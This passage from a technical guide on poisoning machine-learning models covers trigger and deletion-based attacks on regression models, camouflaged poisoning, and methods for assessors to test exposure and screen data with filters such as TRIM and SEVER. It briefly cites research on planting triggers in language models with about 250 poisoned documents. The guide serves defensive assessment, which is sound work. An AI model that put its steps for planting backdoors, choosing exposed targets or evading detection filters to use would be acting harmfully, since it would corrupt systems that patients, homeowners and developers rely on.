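The penalty is most effective against weak triggers because poisoned records add variation along the trigger's direction, and ridge regression shrinks weights least in directions with high variation. A developer who increases λ to stop a strong trigger will lose much of the signal in the clean data before the trigger stops working.

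For classification, more regularisation can help the attacker. Granziol and Flynn count an attack as successful if the triggered input's prediction is above zero. The success rate depends on the average response divided by the spread of predictions, and regularisation reduces both. With a poisoned fraction of about 1% and a ratio of features to records typical of a standard dataset of handwritten digits, stronger regularisation tended to raise the success rate. In regression, the trigger adds the same amount to every input's prediction regardless of the spread, so an assessor should measure that amount rather than the success rate.

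Their tests, which used deep image classifiers rather than regression models, show that other training settings can matter as much. At a poisoned fraction of 0.1%, the trigger worked 77% of the time when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was 0.03, and 2% of the time when it was 0.01. The lower rate also reduced accuracy on clean images from 89% to 85%. At a poisoned fraction of 1%, the trigger worked at least 90% of the time at both rates.

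### The same attack on kernel regression

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, extends the theory to kernel ridge regression, which he uses as a model of very wide neural networks. The attacker adds m records in a tight cluster, all with a label at distance r from the model's baseline. For a Gaussian kernel, the prediction at a triggered input moves by

k₀ × r × m / (c + m),

where k₀ is the similarity between that input and the cluster, and c is the constant that the ridge penalty adds to the diagonal of the similarity table. The shift grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off at k₀r. It is halfway there when m = c. In the house-price example with the narrow kernel, c was 0.25, which is why the prediction moved by 80% of the change in the label.

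The formula assumes that the poisoned records dominate the prediction near the trigger. If clean records lie nearby, the true shift is smaller than the formula predicts. The formula does not require an altered input. An attacker can place the cluster directly on an ordinary target, which makes k₀ equal to 1. With a narrow kernel, a target far from other records is therefore as exposed as a target with an unseen code is in a linear model.

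The triggered input need not match the cluster exactly. At a distance of a tenth of the kernel width, k₀ is still 0.995. The prediction is also nearly flat there, since its slope is the shift multiplied by the distance and divided by the squared width. Granziol concludes that checks for unusually steep predictions can miss an effective attack on a nonlinear model. In linear regression, the slope is the same everywhere, so the planted weight can't be hidden this way.

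As a defence, Granziol adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input. In linear regression, this amounts to a larger ridge penalty. With a Gaussian kernel, it acts roughly like a wider kernel, which increases the influence of more distant honest records on the target's prediction. He proves that the penalty reduces the model's capacity to fit its training data. In his image-classification tests, a stronger penalty always reduced test accuracy, though a worse fit to training data does not always mean worse predictions on new data.

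The following results come from trigger-based attacks on an image classifier with a poisoned fraction of 2%. An epoch is one pass through the training data:

| Penalty strength | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 epochs | 80.9% | 82.1% |
| 100,000 | 90 epochs | 75.2% | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 450 epochs | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 100,000 | 450 epochs | 79.1% | 70.7% |

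After 90 epochs, the stronger penalty nearly stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points. Longer training recovered four of those points but also made the trigger work most of the time again. The paper's conclusion calls some of its networks "immune to data poisoning", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Developers who test such a penalty should repeat the test whenever they change the training schedule.

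### Counting records or measuring their share

Whether the number of poisoned records or their share matters more depends on how much honest data competes with them. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a trigger in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The figure of 250 does not carry over to regression, but the number of records can be decisive there too. If no honest record carries a category code, one false record can set that code's coefficient whether the training set has 1,000 records or a million. For a typical target in a linear model, the share matters, because the number of copies needed to move the prediction halfway to a false label grows in proportion to the training set. In kernel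 regression, a fixed number of records can be enough for an isolated target if the developer keeps c constant as the dataset grows, but a fixed share is necessary if c grows in proportion. An assessor should therefore state the attacker's budget as both a number and a fraction, and compare the number with the count of honest records that resemble the target.

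## Moving a prediction by having records deleted

People who supply only genuine records can still change a prediction by having some of those records deleted. In least squares, a short formula gives the effect of each deletion on the targeted prediction. The formula shows that deletions move a typical prediction very little, but that a few deletions can move a prediction a lot when the data contain extreme records or rare categories.

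### Why developers delete records

Machine unlearning means updating a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Privacy law is the main reason for it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act require organisations to delete a person's data on request. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) cites guidance and precedents from regulators indicating that this duty may extend to models trained on the data.

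The surest way to remove the records' influence on a model is to delete them and retrain from scratch. Since that can take a long time, most research looks for faster methods, some of which only approximate the retrained model. *Deep Regression Unlearning* proposes such methods for deep regression models and describes the problem as largely unstudied until then. Retraining a linear model is quick, so the calculations below assume the developer retrains from scratch.

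A malicious deletion request doesn't require any false data, so checks on incoming records won't detect it. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, calls this a direct unlearning attack. In a preconditioned attack, the attacker first plants records in the training data. These records need not look like poison. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) reports that none of the passive poison detectors it tested on image classification could identify the "informative benign data" that its attack plants and later has deleted.

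The attacker needs the right to have records deleted. A patient can usually withdraw only their own record, but a clinic that contributed hundreds may be able to choose which ones to withdraw.

### What one deletion does

Deleting a record has the same effect as keeping it and changing its label to whatever the retrained model would predict for it, because a record with a residual of zero doesn't pull on the fit. Let d be the necessary change in the label. The record's leverage, h_i, is the weight of its label in its own prediction, so changing the label by d moves that prediction by h_i d. For the residual e_i to disappear,

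e_i + d − h_i d = 0, so d = −e_i / (1 − h_i).

The same label has a weight of c_i in the target's prediction. Deleting the record therefore moves the target's prediction by

−c_i e_i / (1 − h_i).

In the house example, the 140-square-metre sale has a residual of 4 thousand euros, a leverage of 0.6, and a label weight of 0.6 in the prediction for a house of the same size. Deleting it lowers that prediction by 0.6 × 4 / 0.4 = 6 thousand euros, from 416 to 410 thousand. Deleting the 120-square-metre sale, which was 8 thousand below the line, raises the prediction by 4.6 thousand. The formula also holds for ridge regression if the developer keeps the total penalty the same after the deletion.

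The effect is usually small, as the earlier ten-feature example shows. The model is trained on 1,000 records, and a typical target has a leverage of 0.01. The squared label weights sum to that leverage, so a typical label weight is √(0.01/1,000), or about 0.0032. Suppose five records each have a label weight three times that size and a residual of 3σ, with signs that all push the prediction the same way. Deleting them moves the prediction by 5 × 0.0095 × 3σ, or about 0.14σ. Dividing by 1 − h_i adds only a percent or two.

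Adding five copies of the target with labels 3σ away would have moved the prediction as far. But an attacker who adds records can choose more extreme labels, while one who deletes records is limited to the existing residuals. Even five records as favourable as these would be unusual. If the features and the noise are normally distributed, deleting the best five of the 1,000 records moves the prediction by only about 0.07σ. If a clinic had supplied a random 17 of the records and withdrew every one whose deletion moved the prediction in the desired direction, it would typically move it by less than 0.02σ.

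Overall error would not reveal the deletions. In the example with the 0.14σ shift, the MSE on new data rises by about 0.2%. The MSE on the remaining training records falls by about 4% because five of the worst-fitting records are gone. A developer who looked only at training error would therefore think the model had improved.

### The reported attack on regression

In *Unlearning Attacks for Regression Learning*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the first unlearning attack on regression models. The targeted attack first identifies the records that most affect the target's prediction (influential sample selection), then gets the model to erase them (influential sample unlearning). The researchers observed that the influential records generally lie far from the regression plane, which fits the role of the residual in the deletion formula. In tests on five public datasets,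 the attack produced prediction deviations of over 35% by unlearning 0.5% of the data.

The paper's abstract does not name the models, define the deviation or report the effect on overall error. An assessor therefore can't tell from the 35% figure how far a dose or a price moved, or whether the developer would have noticed.

In the ten-feature example, deleting five records, also 0.5% of the data, shifted the prediction by 0.14σ. If σ is 10 milligrams, the shift is 1.4 milligrams, which is 35% of a predicted dose of 4 milligrams but 3.5% of a predicted dose of 40 milligrams.

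The shift also depends on how extreme the deleted records are. If the five records had residuals of 30σ, with σ still describing the noise in the other records, deleting them would move the prediction by 1.4σ, or 14 milligrams, which is 35% of a 40-milligram dose. A deviation of 35% could therefore come from a small clean prediction, a few extreme records, or a model that behaves quite differently from this one.

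### Dropping a few records to overturn a conclusion

Statisticians have studied the same calculation to learn whether a study's conclusion depends on a handful of records, with no attacker involved. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, give every record a score that estimates the effect of dropping it. For a least-squares prediction, the score is the label weight times the residual. They rank the records by score, drop those at the top and refit the model once to confirm the change.

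One of Broderick and colleagues' examples is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. Access to credit appeared to reduce business profit by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. When they removed a single household, the estimate became a gain of $0.40, with a standard error of $3.19. Removing 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

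This model predicts only the average profit for each of two groups, households with access to credit and households without it. Deleting one household therefore moved the prediction for every household in one of those groups by $4.95. The deleted household was so extreme that removing it reduced the squared standard error by 71%.

Outliers are not necessary for this kind of sensitivity, however. According to Broderick and colleagues, the largest change from dropping a fraction α of the data is approximately

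noise × shape.

The noise is the number of records times the root mean square of the scores. The shape depends on the tails of the scores and cannot exceed √(α(1 − α)). In the ten-feature example, the noise is about 3.2σ. With α = 0.5%, the shape is at most about 0.07, so the shift is at most about 0.22σ. With normally distributed data, the shape is about 0.022, which gives the shift of 0.07σ mentioned earlier. Heavier tails can bring the shape closer to its limit and can also increase the noise.

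Collecting more data does not remove a prediction's sensitivity to losing a fixed fraction of the records. With 100,000 records instead of 1,000, deleting the 0.5% that shift it most would still move the typical prediction by about 0.07σ, even though its standard error would fall from 0.1σ to 0.01σ. A small standard error is therefore no evidence that a prediction can withstand deletions. However, the attacker would have to arrange 500 deletions instead of five, which is much harder.

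### Why the worst set of deletions is hard to find

The effect of deleting several records together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In the house example, deleting the 100-square-metre sale lowers the prediction for a 140-square-metre house by 2.5 thousand euros, and deleting the 140-square-metre sale lowers it by 6 thousand. Deleting both lowers it by 14.6 thousand, because each sale had limited the effect of losing the other.

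Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this amplification. If a dataset contains c identical copies of a record, each with leverage h, deleting all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of deleting one. For four copies with a leverage of 0.2, that is 16 times. The opposite, cancellation, also occurs: two deletions that each raise a prediction can raise it less together than one of them does alone.

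Ranking the records once ignores both effects. The simplest ranking also leaves out the division by 1 − h_i, so it can miss even the single most influential record. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 records that follow a slope of −1, then added one record a million units away, which changed the fitted slope to almost +1. The fitted line passed so close to the distant record that its residual was nearly zero, so it received a low score and another record ranked first.

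The same researchers found that two methods that rank the records only once can fail on real data. They predicted house prices from pool area alone, using 340 sales in Ames, Iowa. Removing three sales changed the slope from $208 to −$7 per square foot, but neither method found those three. For a house with a 500-square-foot pool, the pool's contribution to the predicted price would fall from about $104,000 to −$3,000. In a gene-expression dataset, removing 172 of 65,539 records reversed the slope, but the two methods failed to reverse it even with 656 removals.

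A better search removes the most influential record, refits the model, recalculates the effects and repeats. This method passed every test that Huang and colleagues ran, and it took about 75 seconds on 75,000 records with 50 features. Hu and colleagues tested it on predictions for individual inputs, using a regression dataset on concrete strength. For every number of deletions they tried, it moved the predictions further on average than a single ranking did. Hu and colleagues use "greedy" for the single ranking, while Huang and colleagues use it for the repeated search, so a claim that greedy methods fail may refer to either.

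The repeated search can also fail when the record with the largest individual effect is not part of the worst set, because it deletes that record first and never restores it. Huang and colleagues found no realistic example of this failure in the version that calculates the effect of each deletion exactly. But they describe artificial data that Moitra and Rohatgi, in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022), designed to defeat such searches. An assessor should take that case more seriously than a statistician would, because an attacker who contributes records may be able to create it deliberately.

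A search can show that a set of deletions is enough, but it can't rule out a smaller one. In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) calculate a number of deletions that is provably too few. They point out that the same problem covers the prediction for a new input as well as a coefficient, but their tests concern coefficients, in 14 regressions from economics and health research.

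One of these regressions examines whether dictatorships overstate their economic growth, using 3,895 records and 209 columns. Earlier search methods had found a set of 2.8% of the records whose removal reversed the conclusion. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that removing 0.7% or less could not reverse it, so the true minimum lies between the two. In one regression on cash transfers, the smallest set found and the proven lower bound were both five records, so five is the exact minimum. Across all 14 regressions, the smallest set found was at most 3.8 times the proven lower bound.

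Categorical data make these proofs difficult, because deleting the last record with a given code leaves that code's coefficient undefined. Rubinstein and Hopkins developed a second method for such data, but it bounds only changes in the coefficients of the other columns, so it does not directly bound a prediction that also depends on the target's own code.

Targets with rare codes are also especially vulnerable to deletions. Suppose only two patients in a dosing dataset have a certain genetic variant, and the first patient's dose is 10 milligrams above the model's prediction while the second's is 10 milligrams below. If the other coefficients are well determined, deleting the first patient's record lowers the predicted dose for the next patient with that variant by about 10 milligrams. Each of the two records has a leverage of about one half, so the deletion formula gives 0.5 × 10 / 0.5 =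 10.

### Deletions that expose earlier poison

An attacker can also plant false records and use a deletion request to activate them. In camouflaged poisoning, which Di and colleagues introduced, the attacker adds two sets of records before training. The poison set alone would change the prediction for the target, but the camouflage set cancels that change. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks the developer to delete the camouflage set and the developer retrains on the remaining data, which changes the target's prediction.

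In least squares, the cancellation can be exact. Suppose the attacker adds two sales of 140-square-metre houses to the original five, one at 370 thousand euros and one at 462 thousand. These prices are 46 thousand below and above the clean prediction, so their effects cancel and the price rule does not change. If the attacker then has the second sale deleted, the prediction falls by 17.25 thousand euros, as if the first sale had been added alone.

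The camouflage hides the false record's effect on predictions but makes its residual larger. On its own, the sale at 370 thousand pulls the line towards itself and shrinks its residual from 46 to about 29 thousand euros. With the camouflage in place, the line does not move and the residual stays at 46 thousand. The attacker can make the camouflage less conspicuous by splitting it. For example, two sales at 439 thousand would cancel the false sale just as well, but the attacker would then have to get both deleted.

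Di and colleagues tested the attack on image classification, not regression, using support vector machines and neural networks. The attacker aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen test image after the deletion. The attacker altered each pixel by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the poison and camouflage images still appeared to have the right labels. The attack worked against retraining from scratch and against one method of approximate unlearning. These experiments show that camouflage can work in complex models, but they don't measure how far it could move a predicted number.

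Di and colleagues argue that this attack is more dangerous than ordinary poisoning because the attacker can choose its timing. In their example, an attacker waits until just before an election to make a content filter approve a damaging image of a politician. A homeowner could wait until just before a tax valuation, when the developer has little time to notice the change.

An attacker can also use deletion requests to change the uncertainty a model reports with its prediction. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed such attacks and found that existing defences against conventional attacks were ineffective against them. If users rely on a reported range, such as a dose of 30 milligrams plus or minus 5, an assessor should compare both the prediction and the range before and after each batch of deletions.

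## Choosing targets and running a poisoning test

An assessor can test how exposed a model is by poisoning a private copy of its training data with false records, retraining, and comparing the predictions with those of models trained on clean data. The result depends mostly on which targets the assessor picks and whether they separate the effect of the false records from ordinary differences between training runs.

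### Setting the attacker's limits

Before running any attack, the assessor should set the attacker's budget, the permitted values and the smallest deviation that counts as harmful. An assessor who sets these later may be tempted to loosen the limits until the attack works, or tighten them until it fails. The budget should be based on the list of data suppliers. If the largest clinic contributes 5% of the records and a typical one 1.7%, both shares are worth testing, and so is a single record. The limits on features and labels should be those that the developer's software enforces. If nothing rejects values outside the range of past data, the assessor can test values beyond it, up to the most extreme ones likely to get past a human reviewer, and report the missing check separately.

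Testing several budgets is better than testing one, because a large budget shrinks the relative difference between targets. In the ten-feature linear example, ten copies with labels 3σ away moved the unusual target 5.5 times as far as the typical one. With 100 copies, the unusual target would move 2.7σ and the typical one 1.5σ, a ratio of less than two.

### Choosing the targets

The average shift across randomly chosen targets can be small even when some inputs are badly exposed. In the earlier example with ten thatched houses among 1,000, ten false copies moved the prediction for a thatched house by 1.5σ. If the predictions for the other 990 houses each shift by a typical 0.27σ, the average is 0.29σ. Using the largest shift instead of the average doesn't help much in a small sample, because a random sample of 20 houses has an 82% chance of containing no thatched house.

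Attackers usually have a particular patient or property in mind, and those who don't can look for an easy target. The test should therefore include inputs whose predictions someone has a reason to change, such as properties valued just above a tax threshold, and inputs that look most exposed, which in a linear model are those with high leverage. A random sample is useful for comparison. The assessor should try to move each prediction both up and down, since the limits on labels often leave more room on one side.

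### What makes an image easy or hard to poison

The most detailed evidence on differences between targets comes from image classification. In the study of targeted attacks on image classifiers mentioned in the first section (published in 2025, revised in May 2026), the researchers tried to predict from clean training alone which images an attacker could get misclassified. Their main predictor is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), which is how often the model classifies the image correctly over the whole course of training, measured across several training runs on clean data.

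For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they picked the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. They attacked every image towards each of the nine wrong classes, with eight random initialisations, which made 72,000 attacks. The attack, called gradient matching, adds faint noise to some training images so that training on them pushes the model towards misclassifying the target. Smaller tests used other attacks, networks and datasets. All the success rates below come from targeted attacks on classifiers:

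| Test | High-EPA images | Low-EPA images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, planes | 47% | 94% |
| Gradient matching, another network, towards "bird" | 22% | 100% |
| Bullseye polytope attack, pretrained network | 50% | 95% |
| Feature collision attack, pretrained network | 1% | 28% |
| Gradient matching, dogs, 1% of data poisoned | 96% | 99% |
| Gradient matching, dogs, 0.1% of data poisoned | 26% | 66% |
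| Gradient matching, TinyImageNet, one wrong class | 66% | 25% |

In the dog results, as in the linear example, a large budget makes nearly every target easy. But a larger budget did not always overcome the difference between targets. In another test, raising the poisoned fraction from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on high-EPA images only from 64% to 73%.

EPA is less useful for ranking ordinary images than its results at the extremes suggest. Among 200 randomly chosen images of planes, its correlation with the success rate of gradient matching was −0.14, so it explained only about 2% of the variation. For the bullseye polytope attack, the correlation was −0.51. EPA failed to predict success on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, and in the test shown above its predictions were reversed. The researchers attribute this largely to underfitting.

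The model's confidence at the end of training could not replace EPA as a measure of how hard an image was to poison. The researchers compared two groups of plane images that the finished model classified correctly, with average confidences of 99.85% and 99.99%. The attack succeeded against 47% of the lower-confidence group and 91% of the higher-confidence group.

Some of the difference between high and low EPA may reflect the clean model's mistakes. If the clean model already puts an image in the attacker's class, the attack counts as a success even if the poisoning has no effect. The researchers removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class for this reason when they tested two finer measures. One, the poisoning distance, is the smallest single gradient step from the clean weights that puts the target in the attacker's class. The other is a lower bound on the share of poisoned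 data that the attacker needs. For eight of the ten classes, each measure correctly distinguished the wrong class that was easiest to reach on average from the one that was hardest.

The researchers recommend that attack evaluators report success on the images that are hardest to attack, and that defenders protect the easiest ones first. Someone assessing a model's exposure is in the defender's position, so for them the worst case is the easiest target.

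### Which predictors carry over to regression

EPA has no direct counterpart in regression, because a predicted number is rarely exactly right. With ordinary least squares, variation in the target's prediction between training runs can't replace EPA, because the model gives the same prediction every time, even for a target that is very vulnerable to poisoning.

Retraining on random resamples of the data is more informative. For ordinary least squares, the standard error of a prediction is σ√h, where h is the target's leverage. This is 0.1σ for the typical target in the ten-feature example and 0.32σ for the unusual one. Ranking targets by how much their predictions vary between resamples therefore gives roughly the same order as ranking them by leverage. The method can also be used on models without a leverage formula, where a prediction that depends on few records should vary more. There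 seems to be no published test of whether it predicts susceptibility to targeted poisoning in nonlinear regression, so the assessor should treat it as a way to find candidates.

The poisoning distance does carry over. If the loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the number the attacker wants, a linear model reaches that number in one gradient step whose size is one divided by the sum of the target's squared features. In the ten-feature example, the step size is 0.1 for the typical target and 0.01 for the unusual one. With correlated features, leverage is a better guide because it also reflects how tightly the training data constrain the weights in the target's direction.

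The lower bound on the budget doesn't carry over to least squares, where it is zero if nothing limits the records' values. When there are limits, the assessor can instead calculate how many copies of the target would produce a shift s with labels at distance r:

m = s / (h(r − s)).

A shift of 1σ with labels 3σ away takes 50 copies for the typical target and five for the unusual one. These counts are not minimums, because an attacker might need fewer records after placing them further out.

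A small error on the target would be the regression counterpart of the finished model's confidence, and is equally uninformative. In a linear model, the effect of a false record at a given distance from the prediction doesn't depend on the target's true label.

### Training the clean baselines

Before training, the assessor should remove the target's own record from the data, unless the real model would also be trained on it. A clean record at the target's position makes the prediction harder to shift. In the house example, the 140-square-metre house has a leverage of 0.6 with its own sale in the data and 1.5 without it.

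If a model starts from random weights or processes records in random order, the test needs several clean baselines trained with different random seeds. If the target's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3σ between seeds, the difference between one clean run and one poisoned run has a standard deviation of 0.42σ even when the false records do nothing. That difference would exceed 0.5σ in either direction about a quarter of the time. With ten runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.13σ, so a difference of 0.5σ is unlikely to be chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.1σ would take 18 runs of each kind.

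Least squares and ridge regression need only one run for a given dataset. But if the assessor draws the false records at random, the result will vary between draws, so they should repeat the attack with several draws.

### Poisoning the copy and retraining

The assessor should add the false records to a private copy of the data, because a test record left in the live database would poison the real model. The records should enter where a supplier's records normally arrive, before rescaling, encoding or deduplication. If the developer's software deletes exact duplicates, for example, it would reduce ten identical copies of the target to one, so the attacker would have to vary them slightly.

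For a linear model, the assessor can calculate the strongest label changes directly. To test added records, they can start with copies of the target, then try near-copies and, if the model supports it, a gradient search. A control run should include the same added records with correct labels.

Full retraining includes choosing the model's settings again. In their experiments on indiscriminate attacks, Müller and colleagues chose settings by cross-validation on each poisoned dataset. A real developer, unaware of the false records, would do the same and might choose a different penalty or kernel width. The baselines need the same search, or the comparison will mix the effect of the poison with the effect of tuning.

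### Reporting the results

For each target, the assessor should report the prediction deviation, the side damage and how unusual the false records look, together with the budget and limits. Each measurement should come with its standard error, which shows how precisely the test measured the average effect, and the standard deviation between runs, which shows how much the effect could differ in the one model the developer deploys.

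Suppose the poisoned runs shift a dose by 0.8σ on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3σ, and a shift of 1σ would do harm. The average is below that threshold, but if the shifts are normally distributed, about a quarter of training runs would exceed it.

Predictions for non-target inputs also vary between clean runs, so measuring side damage requires a similar comparison. The assessor can compare the average change in these predictions after poisoning with their average change between two clean models.

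The report should list the most exposed targets individually and give the average as background. However, the largest measured effect is partly due to chance. If the standard error is 0.13σ and the attack has no effect on any of 50 targets, the largest measured deviation in the attacker's direction will still average about 0.3σ. Rerunning the top few targets with new seeds removes this bias.

### When the attacker has only similar data

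An assessor can simulate an attacker who lacks access to the training data by giving the attacker separate data. Müller and colleagues set aside a random 25% of each dataset for the attacker, and used 60% for training and 15% for testing.

The same split works for a targeted test. The assessor trains a substitute model on the attacker's quarter, uses it to design the false records, and measures the deviation in the real model. A random quarter of the same dataset gives the attacker an advantage, because it resembles the training data more closely than another hospital's records would.

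The split also leaves fewer training records, which can exaggerate the attack's effect. With 600 training records instead of 1,000, ten copies of the typical target with labels 3σ away would move the prediction by 0.43σ instead of 0.27σ. Six copies, which keep the poisoned fraction the same, would move it by 0.27σ again.

The simpler attack by Jagielski and colleagues described earlier, which gives false records extreme features and labels, needs even less information. The attacker generates the false records using only the average of each feature and how the features vary together, then queries the model to find which extreme label gives the larger error. The attack is indiscriminate, but the assessor can adapt it by giving the false records the target's own features and either the highest or lowest label in the range, depending on which way the attacker wants to push the prediction.

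The adapted attack needs no training data, so an attacker who only wants a large error in one direction loses little by not having any. Not having it matters more to an attacker who wants a specific prediction, because they have to estimate the target's leverage. Suppose they plan to add ten copies of the target and estimate from similar data that its leverage is 0.08, when it is really 0.1. To move the prediction by 1σ, they would set the labels 2.25σ away, but the prediction would move by 1.13σ. For a homeowner who needs a valuation just below a threshold, the extra shift could make it suspiciously low.

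Limited knowledge is a greater handicap for an attacker who wants to alter or delete existing records, because they need to know which records have the most influence. It may also matter more for neural networks, because attacks transferred poorly between the transformers that Anwar and colleagues tested. If an attack does little damage in a substitute-data test, that doesn't prove the model is safe, because the attacker may obtain better data later.

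### Errors that spoil a test

Several mistakes push the measured risk in a predictable direction. The figures come from the examples above:

| Error | Measured risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Using influence functions instead of retraining, for added copies | Too high | For ten copies of the unusual target, the estimate is 3σ and the true shift is 1.5σ |
| Training briefly from the clean weights instead of retraining | Usually too low | The weights don't have time to reach their new values |
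| Tuning the false records on the target in the same runs that the assessor reports | Too high | The records exploit accidents of those runs, which an attacker couldn't foresee |
| Counting seed variation as attack effect | Too high | The average absolute difference between single runs is 0.34σ even with no effect |
| Leaving label values unbounded | Too high | In a linear model, labels ten times as far away move the prediction ten times as far |
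| Testing only typical inputs | Too low | The test finds 0.27σ and misses 1.5σ |

These errors can cancel, so the test may be unsound even when the total is plausible. If full retraining for every target is impractical, the assessor can rank the targets with a quick estimate, then retrain fully for the highest-ranked ones and a few others in case the ranking is wrong.

### The legal reason to test

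Some developers in the European Union will also have a legal reason to test. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The developer's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning.

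Article 15(5) requires measures that suit the risks, and a developer who has never measured the effect of false records will find it hard to show that theirs do. The article doesn't prescribe a poisoning test or a maximum deviation. It is less clear about how the duty applies to a dishonest clinic that has permission to contribute data, because the general requirement covers only unauthorised third parties, while the sentence on data poisoning has no such restriction.

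These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the National Law Review, these include credit assessment and critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

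A dosing model that counts as a medical device could therefore fall under the later date, while an estate agency's price model probably falls under neither. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

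## Screening the training data and what screening misses

Most defences for regression look for records that fit the model badly, then discard them or reduce their influence. These defences can work well against attacks that use extreme records to raise error everywhere. But a few moderately false records near an unusual input can pass the same filters, so protecting a single prediction also requires checks aimed at that prediction.

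### Refitting on the records that fit best

Jagielski and colleagues designed a filter called TRIM. It assumes that the training data contain n genuine records and a known number of poisoned ones, and works as follows:

1. Choose n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residual of every record, including those left out, and keep the n records with the smallest residuals.
3. Refit the model to those records and repeat step 2 until the error stops changing.

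In tests, TRIM took at most a few dozen rounds. It kept the test MSE of ridge regression and LASSO within 1% of the clean model's under the strongest indiscriminate attacks tested.

In those tests, TRIM was given the true number of poisoned records, which a real developer wouldn't know. Müller and colleagues poisoned 4% of three datasets and ran TRIM with assumed fractions from 0% to 10%. Test error rose when the assumed fraction was too low, because poisoned records stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed genuine ones. Their version, iTrim, tries increasing fractions and stops when the training error hardly falls. On the warfarin data, with 2% indiscriminate poisoning, iTrim reduced the median model's average absolute dose error from 11.07 to 8.51, almost the clean value of 8.49. However, iTrim relies on a sharp drop in training error once the last poisoned record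 is gone. Müller and colleagues' attack produces this drop because its labels lie at the ends of the valid range, but milder false labels might not.

TRIM can also settle on the wrong records. In the house example, one of the five recorded prices is false, so TRIM keeps four sales. Only one of the five possible starting sets leads it to discard the false sale, while the other four lead it to discard a genuine one. In three of those four cases, the model predicts a price of 381 thousand euros for a 140-square-metre house, which is further from the 416 thousand predicted from clean data than the 386 thousand predicted without a filter. Trying every starting set and keeping the fit with the lowest error would find the false sale here, but larger datasets have too many possible starting sets to try.

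### Limiting or scoring each record's pull

Huber regression keeps every record but uses a loss that is quadratic for small residuals and linear beyond a threshold. This caps the residual's contribution to each record's influence on the coefficients. The developer has to choose the threshold but doesn't need to know what fraction of the records is poisoned.

Published results for Huber regression conflict. The warfarin attack of Müller and colleagues barely affected it, but Jagielski and colleagues found that on house prices its MSE was 3.28 times that of an undefended ridge model under the same indiscriminate attack. One likely reason is that Huber loss does not cap the features, so a record with extreme features can still strongly influence the fit.

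SEVER, which Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, fits the model and calculates each record's gradient, a measure of how strongly the record pulls on each coefficient. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and scores each record by the square of its gradient's component in that direction. SEVER removes the records with the highest scores, refits the model and repeats the process. It can detect a group of records that pull the same way, even if none of them has a very large residual. The developer has to estimate how many records to remove.

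### Many small fits, or a few trusted records

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces Proda, which draws many small random groups of records to raise the chance that at least one contains no poison. For each group, it fits a model, finds the n records closest to that model, and refits on those. It keeps the refitted model with the lowest MSE.

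If the poisoned fraction is q, a group of g records is free of poison with probability (1 − q)^g. To keep the chance that every group contains poison below ε, Proda needs

ln ε / ln(1 − (1 − q)^g)

groups. Wen and colleagues suggest assuming q = 0.2 if the fraction is unknown, and use ε = 0.00001. Groups of five records then require 29 fits, and groups of 50 require about 800,000. A group must contain at least one more record than there are features, so the house-price data with 275 columns would take more than 10²⁷ fits. Wen and colleagues tested the defence on only three to eight features per dataset because of computing limits. They also measured the error on the records that each defence kept. Discarding the worst-fitting records lowers that figure automatically, so it says little about accuracy on new inputs.

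DUTI, published by Zhang, Zhu and Wright in 2018, uses a small set of verified records. It looks for small changes to the training labels that would make the retrained model agree with the verified records, then flags the training records whose labels would have to change most. The verified records must resemble the inputs at risk, and the developer still has to decide how many flagged records to reject.

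### An attack designed to avoid detection

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that earlier tests overstated how well defences work, because the attackers in those tests tried only to cause as much damage as possible. Their own attack uses the weighted objective described earlier, in which α is the weight on damage and the detection score is lowest for records one σ above or below the clean fit. With this score, lowering α gradually moves the poisoned records from far outliers to ordinary-looking positions. A simpler score that rewarded closeness to the clean fit would not give a smooth trade-off between damage and stealth.

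This works only if damage and detectability are on similar scales. The researchers divide the detection score by the highest value it reaches when the attacker ignores detection, and divide the damage by the model's error before the current batch of poisoned records is added. Without this scaling, the poisoned records in an artificial example jumped from outliers at α = 1 to ordinary positions at α = 0.6, with nothing in between.

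The attacker doesn't know which defence the developer uses, so they design the poisoned records against an undefended model. In the experiments, the attacker replaced genuine records with copies of training records, then adjusted the copies' features and labels. All the attacks were indiscriminate, and the poisoned fraction rose in steps to 45%.

| Dataset | Training records | Features | Models attacked |
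|---|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 | Linear, neural network |
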